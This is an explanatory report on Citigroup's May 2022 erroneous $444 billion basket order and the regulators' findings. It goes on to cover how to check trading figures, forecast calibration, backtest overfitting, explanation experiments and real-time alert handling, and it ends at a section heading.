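On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, markets on the continent were open. That morning a client asked Citigroup's London firm to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares worldwide. The trade would leave the bank with a long exposure, so a trader planned to offset part of it by selling a $58 million basket of European shares, a group of shares traded together. This account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

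The trader could normally build such a basket with a spreadsheet tool, but the tool was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader instead entered the order directly into the order management system and chose a preloaded index of European shares outside the UK. The system accepted either a notional value in dollars or a quantity of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field.

One unit of the index was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries worth about $444 billion. (58 million units at that price would be worth $445.7 billion, and the regulators don't explain the small difference.) Several fields on the screen showed the correct total. The trader checked only one, which multiplied the quantity by the index's closing price on the previous day. That price came from an outside data feed that was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead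 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, presumably with a minus sign because this was a sale, and clicked "Execute".

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings in a single list. The trader could see only 18 lines at a time and would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. The list mixed 65 hard-block messages with 646 soft ones. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders, each above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and removed $248 billion from the basket. Most of the soft warnings were about orders above $50 million or above 30% of a share's average daily volume.

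The soft block on baskets above $100 million should have given the most useful warning, because it was meant to show the basket's total value. But calculating that total also required the missing price, so the warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" was the system's name for the total.) The Prudential Regulation Authority points out that this line was at the bottom of the list. The pop-up had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override the soft warnings, and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

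A last box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", correctly showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was more than 3,000 times what they meant to sell.

The orders then went to Citigroup's execution system, where a VWAP algorithm was to spread them over the rest of the day. The table shows the basket's path from its origin to the market.

| Stage | Number of orders | Notional value |
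|---|---:|---:|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Execution system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm began to trade | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained active until cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm limited the damage more than any of these controls did, because it sent each order to market slowly, in small pieces. In almost 14 minutes it sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

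### Why nobody else stopped it

Three teams could have noticed the mistake or helped someone else notice it. The first was the desk that normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders. It was on scheduled leave, and at 08:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket, it handed its duties to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. One job on the first desk had also been vacant for a year.

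Within six seconds of receiving the orders, the execution system produced 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The alerts did not stop any orders, but the monitoring screen showed that they all came from one trader. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts or the suspensions that followed. When the market fell, its staff answered clients' questions, rang other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. Only after the trader had cancelled the order did a senior manager tell them that Citigroup's own order was the cause.

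The third team monitored all of the firm's electronic trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, so it missed most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the mistake partly by chance. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The trader expected a long exposure of $1.075 billion, but the screen showed a short exposure of $800 million, growing quickly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

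The gap between those two exposures is almost $1.9 billion. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion in total, so its sales alone cannot explain the gap. The client's trade may have been missing from the screen, but neither regulator says so. The trader did not need to explain the whole gap to know that something was badly wrong.

Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. In May 2024 the FCA fined its London firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. Without the discount, the FCA's fine would have been £39.7 million, according to its announcement. That month Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's European firm €12.975 million for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders. BaFin's announcement, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*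 (2024), does not mention the events of 2 May 2022.

### The trader's mistakes and the design's

The trader typed the number in the wrong field, checked only one of the totals on the screen, overrode hundreds of warnings without reading them, and confirmed an order for $196 billion. Confirming the order is the hardest mistake to excuse, because the confirmation box was short and showed the order's total accurately.

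The software made the earlier mistakes much easier to make. It replaced a missing price with a number that produced the expected answer. It put hard and soft warnings in one list and let the trader override all the soft ones without seeing them. It also let an order continue when the system could not calculate the total it was supposed to check.

Traders on this desk had reason to think the pop-up was routine. In November 2020 one of them dismissed a warning about price limits in the same system, and the warning was a sign of a software fault. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders in Europe were right to override soft blocks in this system.

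The most important gap was that London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013. In May 2022 New York's limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole order. The $2 billion limit on each share in the basket was far too high to make up for this, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million within days. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

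The Prudential Regulation Authority called the trader's entry the immediate cause, but held that the firm's controls should have kept the basket from reaching the market. That seems right, because any firm can expect a trader to type a number in the wrong box eventually, and another Citigroup office already had the control that would have made this mistake harmless. Managers were responsible for the failures in monitoring. They had left a job unfilled, relied on a desk that did not normally do this work, and accepted a filter that hid most of the alerts.

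Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London on 13 May. The limit is 69 times the value of the order the trader meant to send, so it would not stop that order if it were entered at ten or even fifty times its intended size. Catching such an error still depends on lower soft blocks and on someone reading the figures properly.

### How to check a figure

The Citigroup order suggests three habits for reading a trading screen. They come from one well-documented failure, and neither regulator tested how many errors they would prevent.

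It helps to predict two related figures before looking at the screen, because a single mistake is less likely to leave both looking right. The trader expected a value of 58 million, and the faulty field seemed to confirm it. But at $7,684.40 a unit, a $58 million basket needs about 7,548 units, and the quantity box showed 58,000,000. Predicting the quantity as well would have exposed the mistake. So would dividing the displayed value by the displayed quantity, which gives a price of −1, and no share index can have a negative price.

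The prediction can be rough. Half an hour after the market opens, the pension fund's trader should expect about 12,000 shares filled, 88,000 still open and a position worth roughly £240,000. If the screen shows 30,000 filled, the trader knows to look into it even before working out the cause.

A useful check compares the order with a figure from another source. The value field on the trader's screen was calculated from the quantity box, so their matching figures of 58 million did not confirm that the order was the right size. The risk screen was a better check because it showed the exposure on the firm's books rather than the number the trader had typed. Before sending the order, the trader could have looked up the index level elsewhere and multiplied it by the quantity. A colleague could also have worked out the size from the client's request before seeing the trader's screen.

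South Korea's regulator drew a similar lesson from the Bithumb error. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) found that three of the five largest exchanges compared their internal ledgers with the coins in their wallets only once a day. The commission told exchanges to make this comparison every five minutes. For payments that staff enter by hand, it also required a third-party check and software that blocks any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan.

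Frequently comparing two sources produces false alarms if they update at different times, as Interactive Brokers' two profit windows do. Staff need to know how large a difference is normal, or they will learn to ignore the check.

The basket warning showed that the system could not find the total, so the check had not taken place and the trader had no grounds for treating the order as safe. A better system would show an empty field instead of −1 and hold the order until somebody supplied the total. A broken feed would then also stop good orders, perhaps including urgent ones that reduce the bank's risk. For a basket of unknown size, the delay seems justified, since a person could calculate the total by hand in a minute or two.

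An empty list of alerts needs the same caution. In May 2021 a fault in Citigroup's order router sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because a software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders four months earlier.

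## Reading forecasts, confidence scores and backtests

An operator can immediately check a position on a screen against another record, because the trades behind it have already happened. The operator can judge a forecast only after the outcome is known, and usually only by looking at many forecasts together.

### What a signal, a score and a range mean

Suppose a model follows the £20 share that the pension fund is buying, and its screen shows "Up", "70%" and "£19.70 to £20.40".

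A forecast of "up" means little unless the operator knows what period it covers and how large a rise counts. If the price rises by a penny, the forecast may count as correct even though a trade based on it loses money after costs.

The 70% is a confidence score. It can be read as the chance that the price will rise only if the model's developers made the scores match past results. In some models a higher score only means a stronger signal, and 0.7 is not a probability. A language model can also give a number just because someone asked for one. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rank ten stocks by their expected return over the next week and give its confidence as a probability. The model put too much weight on recent returns, which tended to reverse, so on average the stocks it ranked higher had lower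 returns.

Even an accurate probability leaves out how much a trade will gain or lose.

The price range should come with a percentage too. An 80% range should contain the actual price in 80% of cases, with the price above the range in about 10% and below it in about 10%. The range is not a limit on losses, because it doesn't show how far the price could move beyond it.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's forecast ranges. They picked 500 cases at random, each a stock in a particular month between 1926 and 2023, gave the model ten years of monthly returns, and asked for an 80% range for the next month. The ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time, while taking the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same ten years did better, at 78%. Of the actual returns, 19% were above GPT-4o's range and 11% below it, compared with the 10% implied on each side. The lower end was about right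 for someone who owned the stock, but a short seller, who loses when the price rises, would have had losses beyond the range almost twice as often as implied. Newer models may do better, but an operator would have to run the same kind of check to find out.

### Checking calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, a firm saves every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, groups the forecasts by stated probability, and counts how many in each group came true. It should include forecasts that nobody traded on, since traders may have picked the ones they liked best.

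Suppose the model marked 200 forecasts 70%, and 116 of them came true, which is 58%. A correct trade gains $100, a wrong one loses $120, and every trade costs $10. If p is the chance of being right, the average result per trade is:

expected result = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss − cost

At the stated rate of 70%, the expected result per trade is 0.70 × $100 − 0.30 × $120 − $10 = +$24. At the true rate of 58%, it is 0.58 × $100 − 0.42 × $120 − $10 = −$2.40. Over the 200 trades, a trader who believed the score would have expected to make $4,800 and would have lost $480.

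Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap. If the true chance were 70%, the share of correct forecasts in a sample of 200 would typically vary by about 3.2 percentage points (one standard error). The actual share is 3.7 standard errors too low, which would happen in about one in 10,000 samples. So the 70% is almost certainly wrong, but it is much less certain whether the trades lose money. The results are consistent with any true rate from about 51% to 65%, or anything from an average loss of $17 to an average gain of $13.

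With only 20 forecasts, the check would have shown very little. Twelve correct out of 20 is 60%, just one standard error below 70%.

These calculations also assume that the forecasts are independent. If the 200 forecasts cover 20 bank shares on ten days, one piece of news can make a whole day's forecasts right or wrong, so they may provide little more evidence than ten independent forecasts.

The next table adds two more groups of forecasts from the same imaginary model, with the same gains, losses and costs.

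| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Actual rate | Expected result per trade |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 300 | 162 | 54% | −$11.20 |
| 70% | 200 | 116 | 58% | −$2.40 |
| 85% | 60 | 37 | 62% | +$5.67 |

The scores are badly calibrated but still useful, because forecasts with higher scores came true more often. The firm could relabel 70% as 58% and trade only on the highest-scoring group. That group contains just 60 forecasts, so the firm should first check whether the pattern holds in new ones.

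A model can also be well calibrated but useless. If a share rises on 52% of days, a model that gives a 52% chance every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which days to trade. The Brier score measures both calibration and usefulness. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. The 200 forecasts score 0.58 × 0.3² + 0.42 × 0.7² = 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored if every forecast had been 50%.

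### Why a high hit rate can lose money

The hit rate is the share of trades that make money. How high it has to be depends on the size of the gains and losses:

break-even hit rate = (loss + cost) ÷ (gain + loss)

In the example above this is 130 ÷ 220, or 59.1%, so being right 58% of the time is not quite enough.

After costs, a strategy might gain $10 on 95 trades out of 100 and lose $250 on each of the other five. It would make $950 and lose $1,250, leaving it down $300 despite a hit rate of 95%. It would need a hit rate of 96.2% to break even. Another strategy might win on only 40% of its trades but earn an average of $60 a trade, because it gains $300 on each win and loses $100 on each loss.

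Rare large losses are easy to miss in a short record. A strategy that wins 95% of its trades has a 36% chance of winning its first 20 in a row. A system can also raise its hit rate by closing winning trades quickly and leaving losing ones open, if the statistic counts only closed trades. Anyone who sees a hit rate should therefore also ask for the average gain, the average loss and the unrealised losses.

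### Choosing the best of many backtests

Before a strategy has a live record, the main evidence for it is a backtest, a simulation on past data. People usually sum up the result with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility of returns. A strategy that earns 10% a year more than cash with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1. Multiplying a daily ratio by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives the annual ratio.

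A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but in any one year its measured ratio varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1. Someone who tests many such strategies will find one that looks excellent. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best annual ratio among N independent strategies without skill, each tested on one year of data:

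expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 10 strategies the result is 1.57. For 100 it is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. Few real funds keep up a ratio that high for long, even though these strategies earn nothing above cash on average.

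A strategy can easily have 100 versions. One common strategy is to hold a share whenever its average price over a short period is above its average over a longer one. Trying ten lengths for each period gives 100 versions.

The highest Sharpe ratio produced by luck alone falls as the backtest gets longer, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, the best of 100 strategies with no skill shows a ratio of about 1.1. Bailey and colleagues calculate that a researcher with five years of data can test no more than about 45 independent versions of a strategy if they want to avoid getting a ratio of 1 by luck.

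Researchers often hold back some data and test the chosen strategy on it at the end. This works if they use that data only once. If they try all 100 versions on it and keep the winner, the data becomes part of the search and no longer provides an independent test.

A standard correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It compares the backtest with the best result that luck would produce, instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives it in this form, where Z turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability:

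DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured daily Sharpe ratio, T is the number of days, and SR₀ is the daily ratio that the luckiest of N strategies would reach. The skewness and kurtosis terms adjust for lopsided and extreme returns. For example, a strategy with rare large losses needs a longer record to show, with the same confidence, that its ratio exceeds SR₀.

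Suppose a one-year backtest shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 3, or 0.189 a day, and the returns follow a normal curve. If the researcher tested only this strategy, SR₀ is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is above 99%. If it was the best of 100 strategies tested, SR₀ is 0.161 and the DSR falls to 67%, below the usual 95% threshold. The DSR is a confidence level from a statistical test, so 67% does not mean that the strategy has a 67% chance of making money.

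The hurdle can become very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had recorded 545 trials by the time it evaluated its planned strategies, and the test covered 139 days. For one strategy, SR₀ was 0.26 daily, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the strategies came close to the hurdle.

A simpler rule of thumb is to halve the Sharpe ratio of any backtest. This would cut the 2.5 that arose by luck to 1.25, which still looks respectable, although the correct figure is zero. The research that CFA Institute (2016) summarises instead cuts low ratios by a larger percentage than high ones.

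All these corrections need a full count of trials, which is harder to get when an AI model does the searching. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had two frontier language models search for trading strategies, testing about 100 candidates in each search. In 37 searches, a candidate had to beat a hurdle based on the trials so far, and 36 of those searches ended without a discovery. In the 16 searches without that hurdle, the software reported a strategy every time. On later data, neither group's strategies did clearly better than zero.

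Gençay also found that adding trials to a search can lower the hurdle. The hurdle depends on the number of trials and on how widely their scores vary. Adding a mediocre near-copy of an earlier strategy raises the hurdle slightly by increasing the count, but lowers it by more by reducing the variation. After 100 trials, adding one average candidate lowers the hurdle by about 0.4%. A firm can prevent this by never letting the hurdle fall, or limit it by setting a minimum for the variation.

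Adjusting for the number of strategies tested can also be too strict if it treats similar strategies as independent. Gençay found that 100 trials were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones because the strategies were so alike. On one year of data, the luckiest of seven independent strategies would show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for the luckiest of 100. An operator therefore needs to know both how many versions the researcher tried and how different they were.

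According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every correction for the number of trials. Running the strategy in a second program is a useful check.

### A bad week or a model that has stopped working

Suppose a strategy passes these checks and has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, with a return of 10% above cash and a volatility of 10%. It will still do worse than cash in about 44% of weeks, 39% of months and 16% of years. About once a year, it will trail cash by 2.6% or more in a single week.

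If the model stops working and its ratio drops to zero, the share of bad weeks rises from 44% to 50%. Nobody can see that difference in a week, or even in a quarter. Suppose the operator wants a test that wrongly condemns a working strategy 5% of the time and catches a broken one 80% of the time. The length of record it needs is roughly:

years ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) ÷ fall in Sharpe ratio)²

That is about six years for a fall from 1 to 0, and about a year and a half for a fall from 2 to 0. Weak strategies are hard to judge even when nothing changes. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before one can be 99.9% confident that it is not noise.

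Private customers often decide on much less evidence. Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* describes a portfolio run with Anthropic's Claude that customers of the Autopilot app can copy. By 4 September 2026, Autopilot reported a 31.1% gain since the portfolio's launch in March, and the portfolio held about $49.4 million. Over half a year, a strategy with no skill can easily have an annualized Sharpe ratio between −2.8 and +2.8. The gain is therefore weak evidence of skill, and part of it may come from a rise in the whole market.

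Operators can usually detect a decline in a model's performance sooner from its forecasts than from its profits, because there are more forecasts to check. An operator needs about 240 independent forecasts to notice, with the same reliability, that a hit rate has fallen from 58% to 50%. A model that makes 50 forecasts a week reaches that number in five weeks, while one that makes a single forecast a month takes 20 years.

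One week of 50 forecasts can reveal only a severe failure. If the model's true accuracy is 58%, it should get about 29 right. It will get 24 or fewer about one week in ten, so 24 is no reason for alarm. A result of 18 or fewer will occur only about once in a thousand weeks, so 18 almost certainly means something has changed.

Frequent checking causes false alarms. If an operator reviews 20 sound models every week and flags any result that has a 5% chance of happening by luck, an average of one model a week will look broken. A firm can use a stricter threshold for weekly checks and keep the 5% threshold for reviews of a longer record, ideally choosing both before any losses occur.

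A frozen data feed, a change of units or a new software release can ruin forecasts overnight, and someone can find these faults in minutes without statistics. The operator should also check whether the forecasts have become less accurate or trading costs have risen. At a hit rate of 62%, the trades in the earlier example earn $6.40 each on average. If the cost of a trade rises from $10 to $18, they lose $1.60 each on average, even though the forecasts are as good as before.

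Regular retraining makes decay harder to detect, because the model trading today may differ from the one that produced the track record. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm can catch this by keeping a copy of the last fully tested version, running it on the same data as the current model without letting it trade, and checking how far their forecasts differ.

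### The dispute over explanations

Calibration tests assess a model's outputs without examining how it works, so they fit FMSB's preference for monitoring outputs better than ESMA's view that trading algorithms should be explainable.

FMSB wants firms, at a minimum, to confirm that the model gives the same output under the same conditions. Monitoring outputs works well for a model that makes thousands of forecasts a month but badly for one that makes only a few, because the firm could trade for years before it had enough forecasts to judge the model. No record, however long, covers market conditions that have not yet occurred.

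Accurate forecasts do not show whether a pricing tool's prices are fair. In FMSB's example, if the tool recommends a worse price for a client, the firm may be unable to tell the client why, or to notice that it treats similar clients differently.

ESMA does not specify whether a firm must account for every forecast or only describe the model's role. The second, less demanding reading seems more likely, because the underlying rule requires compliance staff to have only a general understanding. A firm could list the model's inputs, show which order decisions use its forecast, and measure how the orders change when it alters or removes that forecast, all without tracing the model's internal calculations.

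Neither body provides evidence that explaining individual forecasts helps the people who use them. The usual tool for explaining a forecast is the Shapley value, which divides the forecast among the model's inputs, or features. Suppose a model gives a share a 52% chance of rising with no information specific to that share, 60% given only its price trend, 56% given only its trading volume, and 70% given both. The trend adds 8 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the volume, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. The volume adds 4 or 10 points, which averages 7. Together they account for the 18 points between 52% and 70%.

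This breakdown explains how the model reached its forecast, not how the market behaves. If forecasts marked 70% come true 58% of the time, the 18 points still correctly describe an input's effect on the forecast, but the forecast is too high. The values also depend on what the software substitutes for a missing input, such as zero, an average or a value from a similar case.

### Experiments on explanations and uncertainty displays

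*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations based on eight versions of the Shapley value with no explanation. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky in a total of 3,735 reviews. Everyone saw the model's score, and some also saw a bar chart and short written reasons. No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. With the version that raised confidence most, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation.

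These results are uncertain enough that accuracy could have risen or fallen modestly. Fraud review also differs from trading, because analysts look at one customer's case at a time, while a trader may have seconds to judge a price that depends on everyone else in the market. Still, extra confidence without extra accuracy would be harmful on a trading desk, where it may lead to larger positions. Outside finance, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment with 228 people assessing innovation proposals, in which AI recommendations with explanations led to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

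The main evidence on the other side comes from *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's risk predictions. In a secondary experiment, explanations improved decisions when they complemented something the participant already knew, though participants undervalued them. The same could happen in trading. A trader who sees only a 70% forecast can't tell that it depends on a jump in volume. If an explanation shows this, and the trader knows that one client's large order caused the jump, the trader has good reason to discount the forecast.

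*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) tied some participants' pay to loan repayment, but not others'. Those whose pay depended on repayment sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal a penalty for non-White or female borrowers. Participants who did see such a penalty were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it was the most profitable choice. Explanations can therefore expose unfair treatment that an accuracy test would miss, but a firm can't assume that traders whose bonuses depend on profit will look at them.

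Displays of uncertainty have a similarly mixed record. In some experiments outside trading, people decided better when they saw a well-calibrated range or probability next to a prediction, while other experiments found little effect. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on stocks. In that study, 121 people in the UK read short summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction, with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80%, and could change their answer.

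When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 27% of the time if its stated accuracy was 51%, and 36% of the time if it was 80%. That is a small increase, given that 51% is barely better than a coin toss. Participants' own confidence mattered more, as they switched 42% of the time when they had been unsure and 23% when they had been confident. They were recruited online and had little at stake, and the software assigned the accuracy labels at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to a label but not whether an accurate one would earn them money.

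*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, though it did not test investment decisions. If traders react the same way, a model that shows 70% confidence when it is right 58% of the time would make them overconfident too. Replacing the score with "right 116 times out of 200" would at least give them the model's actual accuracy and the sample size.

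## Watching in real time and handling alerts

Firms must watch their algorithms in real time because a faulty order needs attention within minutes, whereas they can take months to decide whether a forecasting model has stopped working. They need software that alerts staff to unexpected trading. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so much of the work is finding the few that point to a real problem.

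### Two monitors and a five-second limit

Article 16 of RTS 6, whose UK text appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading whenever it is sending orders to trading venues. This includes orders from clients who trade under the firm's code. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent monitor must both watch the trading.

The trader and the monitor notice different problems. The trader knows how the order should behave. In November 2020, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup trader discovered a software fault because a basket of shares was taking too long to trade. Someone who didn't know the plan could easily have missed the delay. The monitor can question an order that the trader wrongly believes is correct.

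Article 16 allows an outside company to be the independent monitor, as long as it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader. ESMA does not accept an IT department in this role. At Citigroup, the desk that watched orders from the bank's own traders belonged to the technology division. The FCA notes that Citigroup set up another team in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent monitoring. In 2021, its internal auditors found that such monitoring existed in some areas but was not extensive enough.

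An alert must appear within five seconds of the event that causes it. The EU sets the same limit for trading venues' own monitoring because, according to the text on EUR-Lex, alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technology allows to be effective. Firms must also have alerts for when an algorithm triggers a venue's circuit breaker, which interrupts trading after a sharp price move.

The five-second limit applies to the software. Article 16 also requires staff to respond "in a timely manner" and the firm to act "as soon as possible", but it sets no time limit for either. When Citigroup's order router was sending 600 orders a second in May 2021, an alert that met the five-second limit could still have come 3,000 orders late. No alert came. After the exchange discovered the fault at 14:27, an IT team at Citigroup asked the execution desk for approval before cancelling the parent order.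 The team had cancelled it by 14:45. At 600 orders a second, about 650,000 of the 1,066,493 orders came after the exchange discovered the fault.

### From alert to action

ESMA expects firms to write down what staff should do in different situations, such as repeated soft blocks, and to match the response to the disruption that could follow. Staff can cancel one order, stop an algorithm in one share or for one client, or withdraw the algorithm altogether.

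Suppose the pension fund's algorithm should have bought 12,000 shares by 8.30, half an hour after the London market opens, but has bought 30,000. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Detect: software compares the fills with the schedule and raises an alert.
2. Rank: the excess is worth about £360,000 and is growing by £12,000 a minute, so the alert goes above one for a small order that the exchange has already rejected.
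3. Assign: one named person accepts the alert. If nobody does so within a minute, the software sends it to someone else.
4. Check: that person compares the screen with the exchange's record of fills and asks the trader whether they changed the schedule.
5. Escalate: if nobody can explain the excess, the monitor pauses the algorithm and tells a manager who can stop the whole desk.
6. Record: the monitor writes down what they saw, what they decided and when.

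Whether staff should check before pausing depends on how fast the fault is building up unwanted positions. Ten minutes of checking would add £120,000 of unwanted shares here, which is probably tolerable. A loop that sends ten $50,000 orders a second would add $300 million in the same time, so staff should pause it before investigating.

Assigning the alert to a named person matters because people in a group may each assume that someone else is dealing with it. With email, the sender also can't tell whether anyone has read the message, and Knight Capital's staff left warning emails unread in 2012. The person monitoring the system also needs the authority to pause an algorithm without approval, because finding an approver would delay the response.

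Records let a second person check the first person's judgment. The FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that some re-examined a random sample of closed alerts. Firms without formal procedures often took longer to close alerts, and at some of these firms a few people were responsible for a very large number. These alerts were about possible market abuse, which staff usually investigate after the trade, so the findings apply only partly to live monitoring.

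### Who covers during leave

Article 16 requires monitoring for as long as the firm is sending orders, so the rota has to follow the exchanges' calendars rather than the office's. Citigroup's mistaken basket of May 2022 came on a UK public holiday, when the desk that normally watched such orders was on leave. The FCA found that cover depended on a "general understanding" that the desk for client orders would take over. The covering desk knew the monitoring software because it used the same program to watch clients' orders, but it did not ordinarily watch suspensions of the bank's own orders, and it did not escalate the alerts.

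A written rota should name a substitute who has watched these orders before and has the access and authority to pause them. Article 16 requires firms to test their contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, but it does not prescribe how to confirm a handover. A firm could run a similar test at each change of shift. The person leaving lists the open alerts and any unusually large trades the desk expects, and the substitute repeats them back. The person leaving remains responsible until the substitute has accepted a test alert on their own screen and the log has recorded both names and the time.

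The substitute's experience with the same kind of order matters because the test alert would show only that they can see the right screen, not whether they know which alerts are dangerous.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose software checks 20,000 orders a day, of which one is faulty. It detects 95% of faults and wrongly flags 0.5% of good orders. Both figures sound impressive, but 0.5% of the 19,999 good orders is 100 false alerts a day, compared with an average of 0.95 real ones. About 105 alerts are false for each real one. The general formula is:

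share of alerts that are real = (f × d) ÷ (f × d + (1 − f) × a)

Here f is the share of faulty orders, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. With these values, 0.94% of alerts are real. Perfect detection would raise that only to 0.99%, because it would not reduce the false alerts from good orders, which outnumber faulty ones by 19,999 to one. If a fault occurs once a month instead of once a day, there are about 2,200 false alerts for each real one.

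Reviewing 101 alerts at three minutes each takes about five hours. An operator who dismissed them all unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every real fault among them.

### Ranking, grouping and raising thresholds

Ranking alerts by value puts those with the most money at stake first. If 40 alerts are waiting and staff handle them in order of arrival, at three minutes each, the most important one waits almost an hour on average. Ranking can bring it to the top at once, but it would also send a loop of small orders to the bottom, along with any order whose value the software can't calculate. Value also leaves out urgency. A £2 million order that must reach an auction in three minutes may need attention before a £20 million order that can be filled at any time that afternoon. It is better to rank alerts by how much the firm could lose by waiting, and to put those with missing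 data near the top.

Grouping combines alerts that probably have the same cause. If 60 of the day's 101 alerts come from three parent orders, grouping them leaves 44 items to check. The operator also sees the total size of each problem, which may be alarming even when each order looks ordinary. However, an unrelated fault may end up in a group, and closing the group then closes that alert too. A group can also hide a risk if it shows only a net value, because a purchase and a sale of the same shares add up to zero even if the exchange has accepted only one of them.

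Raising the threshold eliminates some alerts, including some real ones. We can estimate how many real ones are lost by assuming that the software scores how unusual each order is, and that the scores of good and faulty orders follow two bell curves of equal width. The detection and false-alarm rates above then determine the distance between the curves, from which we can calculate the effect of a higher threshold.

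| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Chance of detecting the fault | Share of alerts that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 10 | 82% | 8% |
| 0.005% | 1 | 63% | 39% |

Cutting false alerts from 100 a day to ten means that the software misses 18% of faults instead of 5%. This can still be worthwhile, because an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. If the operator recognises every real alert when there are about ten alerts a day, the lower threshold is better only if they still recognise at least 87% of the real ones when there are about 100. Designers often overlook this effect on operators. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of cockpit displays, notes that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

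New information can reduce both kinds of error. For example, if the software has a record of a client regularly sending large orders, it can ignore those orders and still flag an equally large one from someone else.

A firm also needs to control who changes a threshold. Citigroup required a risk committee to approve changes to one maximum-value control in its quoting system. Traders did not know they needed this approval, and between January 2020 and February 2021 they changed the control about 985 times without it, including 31 increases.

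### Citigroup's missed sale in May 2018

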